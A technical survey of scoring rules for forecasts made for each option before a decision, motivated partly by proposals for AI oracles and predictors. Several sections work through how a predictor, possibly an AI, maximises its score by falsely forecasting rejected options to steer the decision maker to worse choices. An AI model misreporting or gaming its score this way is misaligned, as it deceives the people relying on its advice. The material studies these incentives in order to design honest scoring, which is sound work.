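# Zero-sum scoring of forecasts made for each option before a choice

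## Forecasting every option before choosing one

Zero-sum scoring of conditional forecasts is a method for getting honest advice from forecasters when their advice affects which option is chosen. A decision maker who must choose one of several options asks two or more predictors what would follow from each. She then scores each predictor on its accuracy for the option she took, minus the average accuracy of its rivals for that option. The method belongs to the theory of scoring rules, which studies how to reward probability forecasts, and much of the recent interest in it comes from proposals for AI systems that only make predictions. It addresses a problem with relying on a single predictor, which is that a false forecast about an option may change her choice, but if she rejects that option, nobody finds out what would have happened and the false forecast doesn't lower the predictor's score.

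A decision maker must choose one option from a list, and exactly one of several possible outcomes will occur. Each option $a$ has a true probability distribution over the outcomes, $q_a$. For each option, a predictor, who may be a human expert or an AI model, reports a distribution $p_a$, called a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of each outcome if the decision maker takes $a$. She reads the forecasts, takes one option and sees one outcome. The predictor then gets one score, which depends on its forecast for that option and on the outcome. This notation is roughly that of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025), which sets out the zero-sum method in full. The paper starts from the convenient assumption that the predictors know every $q_a$, so the only question is whether they will report what they know.

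### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, which is the predictor's reward. If there are only two outcomes, such as a patient dying or living, the forecast is a single number $r$, the reported probability of the first. This literature mostly uses two rules. The Brier score is $-(r-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the first outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores −1. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. It is 0 if that probability was 1 and minus infinity if it was 0. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that current language models train on the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. Machine-learning researchers call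 this cross-entropy loss.

What recommends both rules is that they are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definition: a rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who believes $q$ expects a higher score from reporting $q$ than from reporting anything else. For the Brier score the check takes one line. If the predictor believes the event has probability $q$ and reports $r$, its expected score is

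$$-q(1-r)^2-(1-q)r^2 \;=\; -(r-q)^2-q(1-q).$$

The report $r$ appears only in the first term on the right, which is zero when $r=q$ and negative otherwise. For a predictor with a belief of 70%, the expected score is −0.21 for a report of 70%, −0.22 for 80%, and −0.25 for 50%. The expected logarithmic score is also highest at $r=q$. It equals $q\log r+(1-q)\log(1-r)$, and its slope, $q/r-(1-q)/(1-r)$, is zero only at $r=q$.

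Both calculations hold $q$ still while $r$ moves. In other words they assume that the report has no effect on the event.

The other term, $-q(1-q)$, is the score an honest predictor expects. It is −0.25 at even odds, −0.09 at 90%, and about −0.01 at 99%. The expected logarithmic score also rises over these probabilities, from −0.69 to −0.33 to −0.06 (natural logarithms). An honest predictor therefore expects a better score when the outcome is easier to predict, and this causes all the problems discussed later.

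Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule does not remove the effect. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, leaving aside some technical conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the distribution. Strictly convex means that a blend of two different distributions has a lower expected score than the average of their separate scores, so the expected score cannot be the same for every distribution. If the rule also treats all outcomes alike, the expected score is lowest when all outcomes are equally likely and rises as the probabilities move away from that point.

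This is harmless for a weather forecaster, since she cannot make the weather more regular. Her best policy is still to say what she believes. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores from different places or seasons mixes up the forecaster's skill with the predictability of the local weather.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Many forecasts affect what they predict. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads, and a gloomy economic outlook changes what investors do. This is usually called performative prediction, a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes how a forecast may either make itself less accurate or bring about what it predicted.

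To see what happens to the incentives, write $f(r)$ for the probability of the event once the predictor has reported $r$. The expected Brier score becomes

$$-(r-f(r))^2-f(r)\,(1-f(r)),$$

and now both terms depend on the report. The predictor can raise its score by being accurate, as before. It can also raise it by choosing a report that pushes $f(r)$ towards 0 or 1, and it may give up some accuracy to do so.

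Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the prediction, then decide whether to withdraw their money. With the formula they chose for the readers' reaction, exactly three forecasts, which they call fixed points, are accurate once published: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier score, the 60% forecast scores −0.24 and the other two score −0.09 each. A predictor limited to accurate forecasts would therefore avoid 60% but be indifferent between 10% and 90%, even though the bank probably survives in one case and probably fails in the other. Without that restriction the outcome is worse, because the predictor's best report is a 100% chance of a run. This report raises the true chance to 94.6% and scores −0.054, better than any accurate forecast.

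Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule, not just the one in the example, fails in this way for some reaction $f$, even when the world damps the forecast's influence and only one accurate forecast exists. They also show that, for randomly drawn smooth reactions, the best report is almost never accurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their toy-model simulations, errors above 5 to 10% were common.

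Hudson's main illustration is a hospital. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient the true chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. What should the predictor say? If it says 90%, the patient gets the care and the true figure becomes 20%. If it says 20%, the patient doesn't get the care and the true figure is 90%. No single number is right. (Hudson notes that gradient descent, the usual way of training such a model, would never settle here and would keep swinging back and forth across the threshold.)

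Although no report matches the true probability, the best single forecast is 70%. Any report up to and including 70% leaves the patient without extra care, so the probability of death is 90%. Within that range, 70% is closest to 90% and has the best expected Brier score, −0.13. Any report above 70% triggers the care, which lowers the probability of death to 20%, and the expected score is then below −0.41. Of the patients of this type who receive the 70% forecast, nine in ten die.

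### One forecast for each option

The forecast affects the patient only by changing what the hospital does, so a natural remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one assuming extra care and one assuming none. The right answers are 20% with extra care and 90% without it, whatever the predictor says.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show when a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist. In their example, a forecast of Covid-19 cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which then prevents the cases. In their stylised version, no single forecast can be correct, but the pair "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct and remains so after publication. They prove that if all one knows is the diagram of what causes what, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed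 to exist if and only if the forecast affects the outcome only through the option taken. If the patient reads the forecast and gives up eating, the forecast also affects the outcome in another way, and forecasting each option separately no longer guarantees a correct forecast.

Asking for a forecast for each option predates the worry about performative predictions. On 25 April 1996 Robin Hanson, then a graduate student at Caltech, posted a short web page called *Policy Markets*. To estimate whether re-electing President Clinton would make war more likely, he proposed two markets for bets on war, one where all bets would be called off if Clinton lost and another where they would be called off if he won. The price in each market estimates the chance of war under one election result, and the difference between the prices serves as the advice. His later slides, *Conditional Markets*, extend the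 scheme to troop movements, interest rates and the dismissal of chief executives. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson described it as a simple combination of two old ideas, that speculative markets are good at gathering information and that information is worth most when it bears on a particular decision. In 2010 Othman and Sandholm studied the problem without a market, with one expert who gives a forecast for each of several options and a decision maker who acts on those forecasts.

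Researchers in AI safety came to the same arrangement from another direction. One long-standing proposal is to build an "oracle", a system that answers questions and pursues no goals of its own, and to leave all the acting to people. An oracle is only useful if people act on its answers, so its forecasts will be performative almost by design. *Joint Scoring Rules* is explicitly about this case, and it takes up the obvious objection that nobody would train a model to profit from its influence on the world. Hudson lists four ways it could happen anyway:

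- the model searches over possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score, whether its designers built the search in or training produced it;
- something other than gradient descent does the selecting, such as economic competition between models;
- a model trained only on historical data carries its habits over to a setting where it can affect the outcome;
- developers arrive at powerful models by some quite different kind of training.

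The most developed current design of this kind tries to close off those routes in training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor whose estimates include how likely a candidate action is to cause a specified harm. Surrounding software withholds an answer when the added risk is too high. The predictor is trained on a fixed body of data, and the effects of its answers are never used as a reward. They argue that a predictor trained this way has no stake in the effects of its forecasts, and they prove a bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous one. The bound rests on assumptions about how training behaves and on an argument that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with. One stage of the design exists so far only as a list of requirements. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*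 (2026) addresses the remaining weak point, which is that when several answers would each come true if announced, a predictor scored against events could pick whichever one suits it. The paper proposes having the oracle return a set of values instead of a single one.

Work on scoring rules makes the more pessimistic assumption that the predictor will do whatever raises its expected score. The aim is to find a score under which doing so is harmless.

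### The hospital with two forecasts

With two forecasts, the hospital can no longer use its 70% threshold and needs another way to choose. A decision rule is a procedure, fixed in advance, that selects an option based on the reported forecasts. The obvious one is the max rule, which selects the option whose forecast the decision maker likes best. Under this rule, the hospital gives extra care if the forecast mortality is lower with it than without it.

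Suppose the hospital uses the Brier rule to score whichever forecast it can check. An honest predictor reports a 90% risk without care and a 20% risk with it. The patient gets care, and the predictor's expected score is −0.16. If the predictor instead falsely reports a 95% risk with care, care looks harmful and the hospital withholds it. The hospital then scores only the true 90% forecast, and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.09. The lie also does better under the logarithmic rule, with an expected score of −0.33 rather than −0.50. Any false figure above 90% for the risk with care gives the same result, because the hospital withholds care and can't check that forecast.

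Forecasting every option therefore solves only part of the problem. The predictor no longer has to adjust each forecast for that forecast's own effect on the outcome, but it can still influence which forecast the hospital gets to check, and it scores better by steering towards the option with the more predictable result. It gains by lying when the better option is also the less predictable one. If extra care cut mortality to 5%, an honest predictor would expect a score of about −0.05 and would have no reason to keep the patient from getting that care. The hospital cannot tell beforehand which situation it is in, because that is part of what it is asking the predictor.

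An obvious fix is to pay the predictor extra whenever the patient lives, but then the score would no longer be symmetric, a property Hudson wants to keep. A symmetric score stays the same if the labels "dies" and "lives" are swapped in both the forecast and the record. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both symmetric. With a symmetric score, the decision maker only has to say which forecast she prefers. She doesn't have to tell the predictor how much she values each outcome. A hospital counting deaths might need only a short list of values, but for an AI system advising on large questions, the list would amount to a full statement of human values, which nobody knows how to write.

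In theory, a lone predictor gives the report with the highest expected score. When there are several predictors, each one's best report can depend on what the others report, so theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of reports in which no predictor can raise its expected score by changing only its own report.

The hospital would not see the lie in its records. Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts that are correct for the options that can actually occur from forecasts that are also correct for the options that can't. The lying predictor's forecast is correct in the first sense, because it said that 90% of these patients would die without extra care, they went without it, and about 90% of them died.

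## How a lone predictor gains by misreporting an option that is not taken

Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) contains an example that later papers repeatedly use. A decision maker has two options, each of which either succeeds or fails. Option 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and option 2 with probability 0.25, and the predictor knows both probabilities. The decision maker wants success, so she follows the max rule and takes the option with the higher forecast probability of success. She then rewards the predictor with the logarithmic score for its forecast of that option.

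If it reports them honestly, she takes option 1. The forecast gave probability 0.5 to success and 0.5 to failure, so the score is $\ln 0.5=-0.693$ whatever happens. Now suppose the predictor reports 0.2 for option 1 and stays honest about option 2. Option 2 now looks better, she takes it, and the predictor's expected score is

$$0.25\ln 0.25+0.75\ln 0.75=-0.562.$$

The lie gains the predictor 0.131 and halves her chance of success. She never tries option 1, so no outcome can count against the false 0.2. (Othman and Sandholm's own figures are 0.7 for honesty and 0.756 for the lie, because they use base-10 logarithms and add 1.)

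As in the hospital example, the exact false figure doesn't matter. Any report below 0.25 works equally well. Even a report of zero, which would normally risk an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, carries no risk here because the option is not taken and the forecast is never scored.

To gain, the predictor has to misreport the option she rejects. Overstating option 2 so that she takes it doesn't work. If the predictor honestly reports 0.5 for option 1, it has to report more than 0.5 for option 2, and she then scores that forecast against a true probability of 0.25. A report of 0.6, for instance, has an expected score of −0.815, which is worse than the predictor would get by being honest.

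The same method works for any number of options. For each option, the predictor calculates the score it would expect if it forecast that option honestly and the decision maker took it. It then reports honestly on the option with the highest expected score and forecasts worse outcomes for all the others. The decision maker, following the max rule, takes the honestly forecast option, so the predictor has in effect made the choice.

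### No score makes every forecast honest

The logarithmic score fails here. Othman and Sandholm's Theorem 1 shows that no score can make the predictor strictly prefer to tell the truth about both options when the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that it picks one option for certain once the forecasts are in.

The proof needs only two sets of beliefs that differ about an option the decision maker won't take. Let belief A be (0.5, 0.25) and belief B be (0.5, 0.1), where the first number is for option 1. Under the max rule, reporting either one leads to option 1. Since A and B agree about option 1, for each report, a predictor who holds A expects the same score as a predictor who holds B. If the score were strictly proper, the first predictor would expect a strictly higher score from reporting A than from reporting B, and the second would expect the reverse. These requirements contradict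 each other, so the score can't be strictly proper. The argument works even if the scoring formula uses the forecasts for both options.

Other deterministic rules fare no better, because each of them has such a pair somewhere. (With two options, fix the forecast for option 1 at 0.5 and vary the other. If two of these reports lead to option 1, they are the pair. If not, all but one at most lead to option 2. Now repeat this with the first forecast at 0.6. Either a pair turns up, or some forecast for option 2 leads to option 2 both times, and those two reports are the pair.)

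*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extends the result to some random rules. If a rule gives an option no chance of being chosen, and the forecast for that option can change without affecting the other options' chances of being chosen, then no strictly proper score exists for the rule. The paper leaves open whether such scores exist for the other rules that exclude some option.

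The same result follows from a geometric argument. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, place scores for decision rules in a general theory of truthful reporting. For any fixed report, the expected score is linear in the predictor's beliefs. If honesty is always optimal, the honest expected score is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. Strict properness would require it to be strictly convex, so it could not be constant along any line segment of beliefs. But changing the predictor's beliefs about an option that the decision maker won't take doesn't change the honest expected score, so the score can't be strictly proper.

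### Honesty about the option taken

The theorem may be less damaging than it looks. Chen and Kash point out that the decision maker doesn't much mind wrong figures for options she doesn't take, as long as she gets accurate figures for the option she takes.

She can't simply drop the word "strictly", though. A score is proper for a decision rule if no false report has a higher expected score than the honest one. A score that is always zero meets this condition for every rule, but it gives the predictor no reason to tell her anything.

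Othman and Sandholm's compromise is quasi-strict properness. In Chen and Kash's version, a score is quasi-strictly proper for a decision rule if it meets two conditions:

- no false report has a higher expected score than the honest report;
- a report that is false about an option it gives any chance of being taken has a strictly lower expected score than the honest report.

Chen and Kash reworded Othman and Sandholm's original definition to deal with ties. If both options truly succeed half the time, a predictor can report 0.4 for option 1, send the decision maker to option 2, and expect the same score as from an honest report. The original definition counts this as a failure, but Chen and Kash's doesn't, which seems better because the decision maker has lost nothing.

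The logarithmic score fails the first condition in the example. To see which scores pass, suppose that the predictor gets $f(p)$ if the chosen option succeeds and $g(p)$ if it fails, where $p$ is its forecast for that option. An honest predictor who believes $p$ then expects

$$T(p)=p\,f(p)+(1-p)\,g(p).$$

Othman and Sandholm prove (Theorem 5) that a score can be quasi-strictly proper with the max rule only if $T$ rises with $p$. That is, an honest predictor's expected score must be higher when the chosen option is more likely to succeed.

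Suppose instead that $T$ were lower at some $p$ than at some smaller $p'$. Give the two options these success probabilities. Honesty leads the decision maker to the better option and earns $T(p)$. Reporting a figure below $p'$ for the better option leads her to the worse one and earns $T(p')$, which is more. So $T$ can never fall. It can't be level either: the score has to be strictly proper for whichever option she takes, which makes $T$ strictly convex, and a strictly convex function that has the same value at two points dips between them. (The argument sets aside the case $p'=0$, which leaves no lower figure to report.)

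A rising $T$ is also enough, provided the score is strictly proper for a single forecast. Whichever option a report leads to, the predictor's expected score is at most $T$ at that option's true probability. Because $T$ is rising, this limit is highest for the best option, which is the one chosen when the predictor reports honestly.

The logarithmic score doesn't meet the condition. Keep option 2 at 0.25 and let the true probability for option 1 vary:

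| True success probability of option 1 | Expected score if honest | Expected score if it reports 0.2 for option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.611 | −0.562 |
| 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.562 |
| 0.70 | −0.611 | −0.562 |
| 0.75 | −0.562 | −0.562 |
| 0.90 | −0.325 | −0.562 |

As option 1 improves from 0.25 to 0.5, the decision maker's prospects double, but the honest predictor's expected score gets worse. Honest reporting matches the expected score from lying only when option 1 reaches 0.75.

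### Why every symmetric score fails

The trouble with the logarithmic score is its symmetry. For a symmetric score $f(p)=g(1-p)$, and substituting this into the definition of $T$ gives

$$T(1-p)=(1-p)\,f(1-p)+p\,g(1-p)=(1-p)\,g(p)+p\,f(p)=T(p).$$

An honest predictor therefore expects the same score from an option that succeeds 25% of the time as from one that succeeds 75% of the time. This means the expected score cannot keep increasing as the probability of success goes from 0 to 1. It follows that no symmetric score is quasi-strictly proper with the max rule, which is Othman and Sandholm's Theorem 6.

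The argument carries over to three or more outcomes, at least for a decision maker who ranks options by expected value. Suppose two forecasts are the same except that their outcomes are relabelled, and she prefers the first. Under a symmetric score, both have the same honest expected score. Their average has a lower one, because the honest expected score is strictly convex, yet she prefers the average to the second forecast. If one option's true distribution is the average and the other's is the second forecast, the predictor does better by steering her to the option with the second forecast. With two outcomes and forecasts of 0.75 and 0.25, the average is 0.5, as in Othman and Sandholm's example.

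With two options and two outcomes, the predictor gains by lying exactly when the two success probabilities add up to less than 1. Since $T$ is lowest at 0.5 and rises equally on either side, the predictor prefers the option whose success probability is further from 0.5, and this is the worse option when the sum is below 1. The same test applies to every symmetric strictly proper score, so changing from the logarithmic score to the Brier score doesn't help. In the hospital example, the survival rates are 80% with extra care and 10% without, which add up to 90%, so the predictor gained by lying.

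The predictor therefore steers the decision maker to the worst option when every option is more likely to fail than to succeed, but has no reason to lie when every option is more likely to succeed. This means it misleads her most when the outlook is bad, which is presumably when she most wants advice.

Suppose each option's success probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With two options and honest forecasts, the max rule succeeds two-thirds of the time on average. With a lone predictor maximising a symmetric score, it succeeds half the time, no better than choosing by coin toss. With ten options, honest forecasts raise the success rate to 91%, but the predictor's preferred reports leave it at 50%. They lead the decision maker to an option that is either very likely to succeed or very likely to fail, and the two cases are equally likely.

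The predictor's gain can also be tiny compared with the decision maker's loss. If the options succeed with probabilities 0.94 and 0.05, the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.227 for reporting honestly and −0.199 for steering her to the second option. The predictor gains less than 0.03, while her chance of success falls from 0.94 to 0.05.

Chen and Kash's paper shows how much the failure depends on the max rule. They give a general method for building quasi-strictly proper scores. If a deterministic rule picks the option whose forecast has the highest value under some strictly convex function, that function can serve as $T$. The predictor and the decision maker then rank the options the same way. One of their examples, which they call strange, is the rule that takes the option whose success probability is furthest from 0.5. For this rule, their method produces the Brier score plus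 a quarter, which is symmetric. So a symmetric score can make a lone predictor honest about the option taken, if the decision maker takes the most predictable option even when it is likely to fail.

Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result applies specifically to a symmetric score used with a single predictor and the max rule. Scores that favour some outcomes over others can avoid it, as can choosing partly at random or scoring several predictors against one another.

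Hudson makes the broader practical claim that no combination of a symmetric score and a decision rule lets the decision maker always take the option she prefers. If the predictor's best report is honest, this follows directly, because a deterministic rule that picks her preferred option from every honest report is the max rule. The proof doesn't by itself exclude a rule that decodes false reports. Building the decoding into the score would make the predictor honest and restore the max rule, but the new score need not be symmetric.

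### What the lie depends on

Three features of the example make the lie profitable, and it helps to remove them one at a time.

First, the predictor gains from misreporting only if the choice depends on its report. If the decision maker has already committed to option 1, reporting 0.2 for that option has an expected score of −0.916, compared with −0.693 for reporting the true probability, so the predictor has a reason to be accurate about option 1. Its forecast for option 2 then affects neither the choice nor the score.

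Second, the predictor gains only if the rejected option goes unscored. An investor who buys one of two listed shares can still look up the price of the other. If she scores both forecasts, the false 0.2 lowers the predictor's score by 0.223 with no offsetting gain, because both options count towards the score whichever she buys. A hospital can't score both forecasts, because it never sees how the same patient would have fared under the other treatment. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which designs payments for advice written in ordinary language, assumes that the advice cannot influence the outcomes it uses. It notes that this assumption fails whenever the person advised always follows the advice and sees only the outcome of the chosen action. For that case, it still cites Othman and Sandholm's result as the limit.

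Third, the options have to differ in predictability. If they succeed with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the predictor expects a score of −0.056 from either, so it gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth. Whether the decision maker gets the near-certain success or the near-certain failure then depends on how the predictor breaks the tie.

The predictor does not need a stake in the decision to gain by misreporting. Chen and Kash assume that it cares only about its expected score, and about the choice of option only as far as the choice affects that score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that Othman and Sandholm also assume the predictor has no direct interest in the decision, then turns to experts who do. An expert with such an interest, such as a manager forecasting the results of closing her own department, has a second reason to lie. Replacing her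 with a disinterested outsider removes only that second reason.

Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scores generally fail to elicit correct forecasts even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the option taken.

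## Paying a predictor by how well things turn out

A lone predictor stops gaining from steering the decision maker to a worse option if it earns enough extra when the chosen option turns out well. Othman and Sandholm give a score of this kind for options that either succeed or fail. If the predictor forecasts success with probability $p$ for the option the decision maker takes, it gets $1-(1-p)^2$ when the option succeeds and $-p^2$ when it fails. These are the Brier payments with a bonus of 1 for success. The bonus makes the score asymmetric, so the impossibility result for symmetric scores doesn't apply.

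If the option's true chance of success is $q$, the predictor expects

$$q\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]-(1-q)\,p^2 \;=\; q^2-(p-q)^2.$$

The second term is the usual penalty for inaccuracy. An honest predictor incurs no penalty and earns $q^2$, which is higher for a better option.

In the example with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the decision maker chooses option 1 if the predictor is honest, and the predictor's expected score is 0.25. If the predictor reports 0.2 for option 1, she chooses option 2 and the expected score is 0.0625. If it instead reports 0.6 for option 2, she also chooses option 2, but the inaccurate forecast lowers the expected score to −0.06. In the hospital example, the predictor's expected score is 0.64 if it is honest and the patient gets extra care, and 0.01 if it lies and the patient goes without.

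With the Brier score, the bonus must be at least 1 to ensure that the predictor never gains by lying. With a bonus of 0.5, the predictor still gains by lying whenever the two options' success probabilities add up to less than 0.5. No fixed bonus is enough for the logarithmic score. With a bonus of 3, the predictor still prefers the worse of two options if both succeed less than 4.7% of the time.

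Othman and Sandholm's Theorem 7 gives the condition for all differentiable scores of this type. With $f(p)$ and $g(p)$ again standing for the payments on success and failure, the condition for every $p$ between 0 and 1 amounts to

$$p\,f'(p)+(1-p)\,g'(p)=0,\qquad f'(p)>0,\qquad f(p)>g(p).$$

The first two parts make the score strictly proper for a single forecast. Given the first part, the slope of the expected score from an honest forecast is $f(p)-g(p)$, so the third part makes that expected score rise with $p$. The predictor must always score higher after a success than after a failure, even if it forecast failure. The plain Brier score breaks this requirement. After a forecast of 0.1, it gives −0.81 for a success and −0.01 for a failure, so the predictor does better if the option fails. With the bonus, the scores are 0.19 and −0.01.

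### What payment can draw out of one predictor

With two outcomes, the decision maker only has to tell the predictor which one is good, but with more than two she has to say how good each one is. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out what is possible in this case. The decision maker has a utility function, which scores how much she values each outcome, and she wants the option with the highest expected utility. The predictor recommends an option and forecasts its outcome. She follows the recommendation, sees what happens and pays according to the forecast and the outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the payment formula a decision scoring rule, and it is proper if the predictor can never do better than to recommend the best option and forecast its outcome honestly.

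Their main negative result is that a proper rule can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and what its expected utility is. If the decision maker also sees some private evidence before choosing, the rule can reward an honest forecast of that evidence too. It can't strictly reward honesty about the rest of the forecast, such as the probability of a particular outcome.

Suppose a hospital values full recovery at 1, lasting disability at 0.5 and death at 0. The best treatment leads to recovery 40% of the time, disability 20% and death 40%, so its expected utility is 0.5. A predictor that forecasts 25% recovery, 50% disability and 25% death understates the risk of death by 15 percentage points. The expected utility of the false forecast is also 0.5, and under any proper rule the predictor expects the same payment for it as for the truth.

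The first of the proof's two steps shows that an honest predictor's expected payment depends only on expected utility. The treatment has an expected utility of 0.5, so it is better than a gamble that gives recovery with probability 49% and death otherwise. If an honest forecast of the gamble had a higher expected payment, a predictor choosing between the two would recommend the gamble, the worse option. The expected payment for the treatment must therefore be at least as high as for any gamble with a recovery chance below 50% and, by the same reasoning, no higher than for any gamble with a chance above 50%. Because the honest expected payment varies continuously with the chance of recovery, the payment for the treatment must equal the payment for the 50% gamble. The same is true of every other forecast with an expected utility of 0.5.

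The second step relies on the false forecast being the average of the true forecast and a third one of 10%, 80% and 10%, which also has an expected utility of 0.5. If the false forecast were true, reporting it would earn the common payment from the first step. That payment is the average of what the report earns under the treatment's real probabilities and what it earns under the third forecast's. Neither amount can exceed the common payment, because under a proper rule no report earns more than an honest one. Since they average to the common payment, both must equal it, so the false report earns as much as the true one.

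The result has two exceptions. A rule can penalize a forecast that assigned zero probability to an outcome that occurred, and the argument doesn't cover options whose expected utility is as high or as low as possible. With only two outcomes, the limit makes no difference, because the expected utility determines the whole forecast.

If the decision maker still tries to reward the full forecast, the predictor can again gain by recommending a worse option. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example with $m$ outcomes in which the best option makes all outcomes equally likely and another option is certain to lead to a bad one. Under a version of the Brier score that gives 1 for a perfect forecast, the predictor scores 1 for recommending the bad option and $1/m$ for recommending the best.

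### Selling the predictor a share

Apart from such edge cases, every proper decision scoring rule works like a sale of shares in the decision maker's project. Each share pays 1 for every unit of utility she ends up with. A predictor that holds shares earns more when the project goes well, so it recommends the best option. If she gives it a fixed number of shares, she learns only which option is best. To learn the expected utility as well, she sells shares at a price that rises with each purchase. The predictor buys until the next share costs as much as it expects a share to pay, so the number it buys reveals that expectation. The prices must not depend on which option it recommends.

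Othman and Sandholm's score is a sale of this kind. The payment is $1-(1-p)^2 = 2p-p^2$ on success and $-p^2$ on failure, so a predictor that reports $p$ buys $2p$ shares in the option's success for a total of $p^2$. At $p=0.5$ it buys one share, worth 0.5 to it, for 0.25. At $p=0.25$ it buys half a share, worth 0.125 to it, for 0.0625.

All this assumes that the predictor's information is fixed. If it first has to do research, the rising price can favor research that doesn't help the choice. Suppose option 1's success probability is either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal odds, and option 2's has a one-in-ten chance of being 0.7 and is otherwise 0.2. On current information the figures are 0.6 and 0.25, so option 1 is better. Investigating option 1 could never change the choice, because even 0.3 is higher than 0.25, but it raises the predictor's expected score from 0.36 to 0.45. Investigating option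 2 could change the choice, yet it raises the expected score by only 0.013. A predictor that can investigate only one option will therefore pick option 1, whereas with a fixed share it would gain only by investigating option 2.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, report that fixed shares are the only payments that reward an honest recommendation without ever giving the predictor this kind of preference for irrelevant research. The paper itself asks how large the share should be when the decision maker doesn't know what research costs. For one expert the answer is half. If the research turns out to be free, she has given away half its value for nothing. If it costs slightly more than half its value, the expert won't do it and she loses nearly half. Any other share makes one of these two losses larger. With $n$ experts, the best guarantee comes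 from giving each of them $1/(n+1)$ of the proceeds, which leaves her with a share no larger than any of theirs. (Hudson's reference list gives this paper as the source for rewarding an expert by the resulting utility, but the characterisation of proper rules is in *Decision Scoring Rules*.)

### One predictor to recommend and another to forecast

Adding more experts doesn't by itself remove the limit on what a decision maker can learn by paying them. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that an expert's payment must still take the form of a decision scoring rule if that expert might hold any belief about the options, whatever the other experts have said. In particular, no expert may profit when the project fails. They also show that the decision maker can't pay experts according to how much their reports change her mind, and that an expert with nothing useful to add still expects to be paid.

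The limit does not apply when one expert's recommendation is final. In one of their examples, the first expert sometimes knows for certain which option is best, and the decision maker then follows its advice whatever the second expert says. Because the second expert cannot influence the choice in that case, the decision maker can safely pay for its forecast with the Brier score.

Oesterheld later turned this idea into a general scheme, offered as an alternative to zero-sum scoring. One predictor recommends an option, and the decision maker takes it. A second predictor, told of the recommendation, forecasts the outcome. The decision maker pays the first in proportion to the utility she gets and the second by an ordinary strictly proper score. If options 1 and 2 have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the first predictor recommends option 1 because its expected utility is 0.5 units rather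 than 0.25. Under the logarithmic score, the second would expect a higher score from forecasting option 2, which is more predictable, but it cannot affect the choice, so its best report is the true 50%.

Together, the two predictors supply the best option and a full, honest forecast for it. Zero-sum scoring does too, but its proof assumes that the predictors share the same beliefs. The two-role scheme doesn't need that assumption. Even if the second predictor thinks the recommendation is a mistake, it does best by forecasting what it believes.

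The scheme doesn't combine the two predictors' knowledge. If only the second predictor knows that option 1 will fail, the decision maker still takes option 1 and learns of the danger from the forecast. Letting the first predictor read the second's forecasts for every option before making a recommendation would combine their knowledge, but would also give the second predictor a reason to mislead the first. The same would happen if the decision maker could reject a recommendation after reading the forecast. Oesterheld suggests some safer additions, such as asking the first predictor for the expected utility, scoring its answer with a decision scoring rule, and showing that answer to the second.

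### Who has to judge what

If two predictors with separate roles can do the job without shared beliefs, zero-sum scoring needs some other advantage. Hudson says its advantage is that it never rewards anyone according to the decision maker's utility. Hudson argues that a utility function is often difficult to specify outside narrow settings, and that paying a predictor by utility can fail when the outcome changes what the decision maker values or her ability to report it honestly. In discussion with Oesterheld, Hudson argued that if the decision maker could write down her utility function in advance, she could train an AI system to maximise it directly and wouldn't need a predictor. Hudson later objected to the alternative of having her report her utility afterwards, because the predictor would then gain from outcomes in which someone has bribed or threatened her into a good report.

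Oesterheld replied in the original discussion that decision scoring rules don't need a written utility function. The predictor can forecast every option in full, and the decision maker can choose the one she likes best. Afterwards she rates the single outcome that occurred and bases the payment on that rating. Zero-sum scoring spares her the rating, but it requires her to compare whole probability distributions, which he thinks is much harder. To maximize expected utility, she has to judge every outcome that might happen and weigh each by its probability. Oesterheld also worries that predictors will look for options whose distributions look good to people, who make systematic mistakes about risk.

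Hudson responded that it is safer for a person to read the forecasts and choose for herself than to leave the choice to a utility function, because optimizing a formula tends to produce outcomes that are bad in ways the formula left out. Oesterheld pointed out that she can choose for herself under either method.

He is right about that, but then his method is no longer the easier one. A decision maker who rates only one outcome has left the choice to the predictor. If she chooses for herself, she has to compare distributions under either method, and under a decision scoring rule she also has to rate the outcome.

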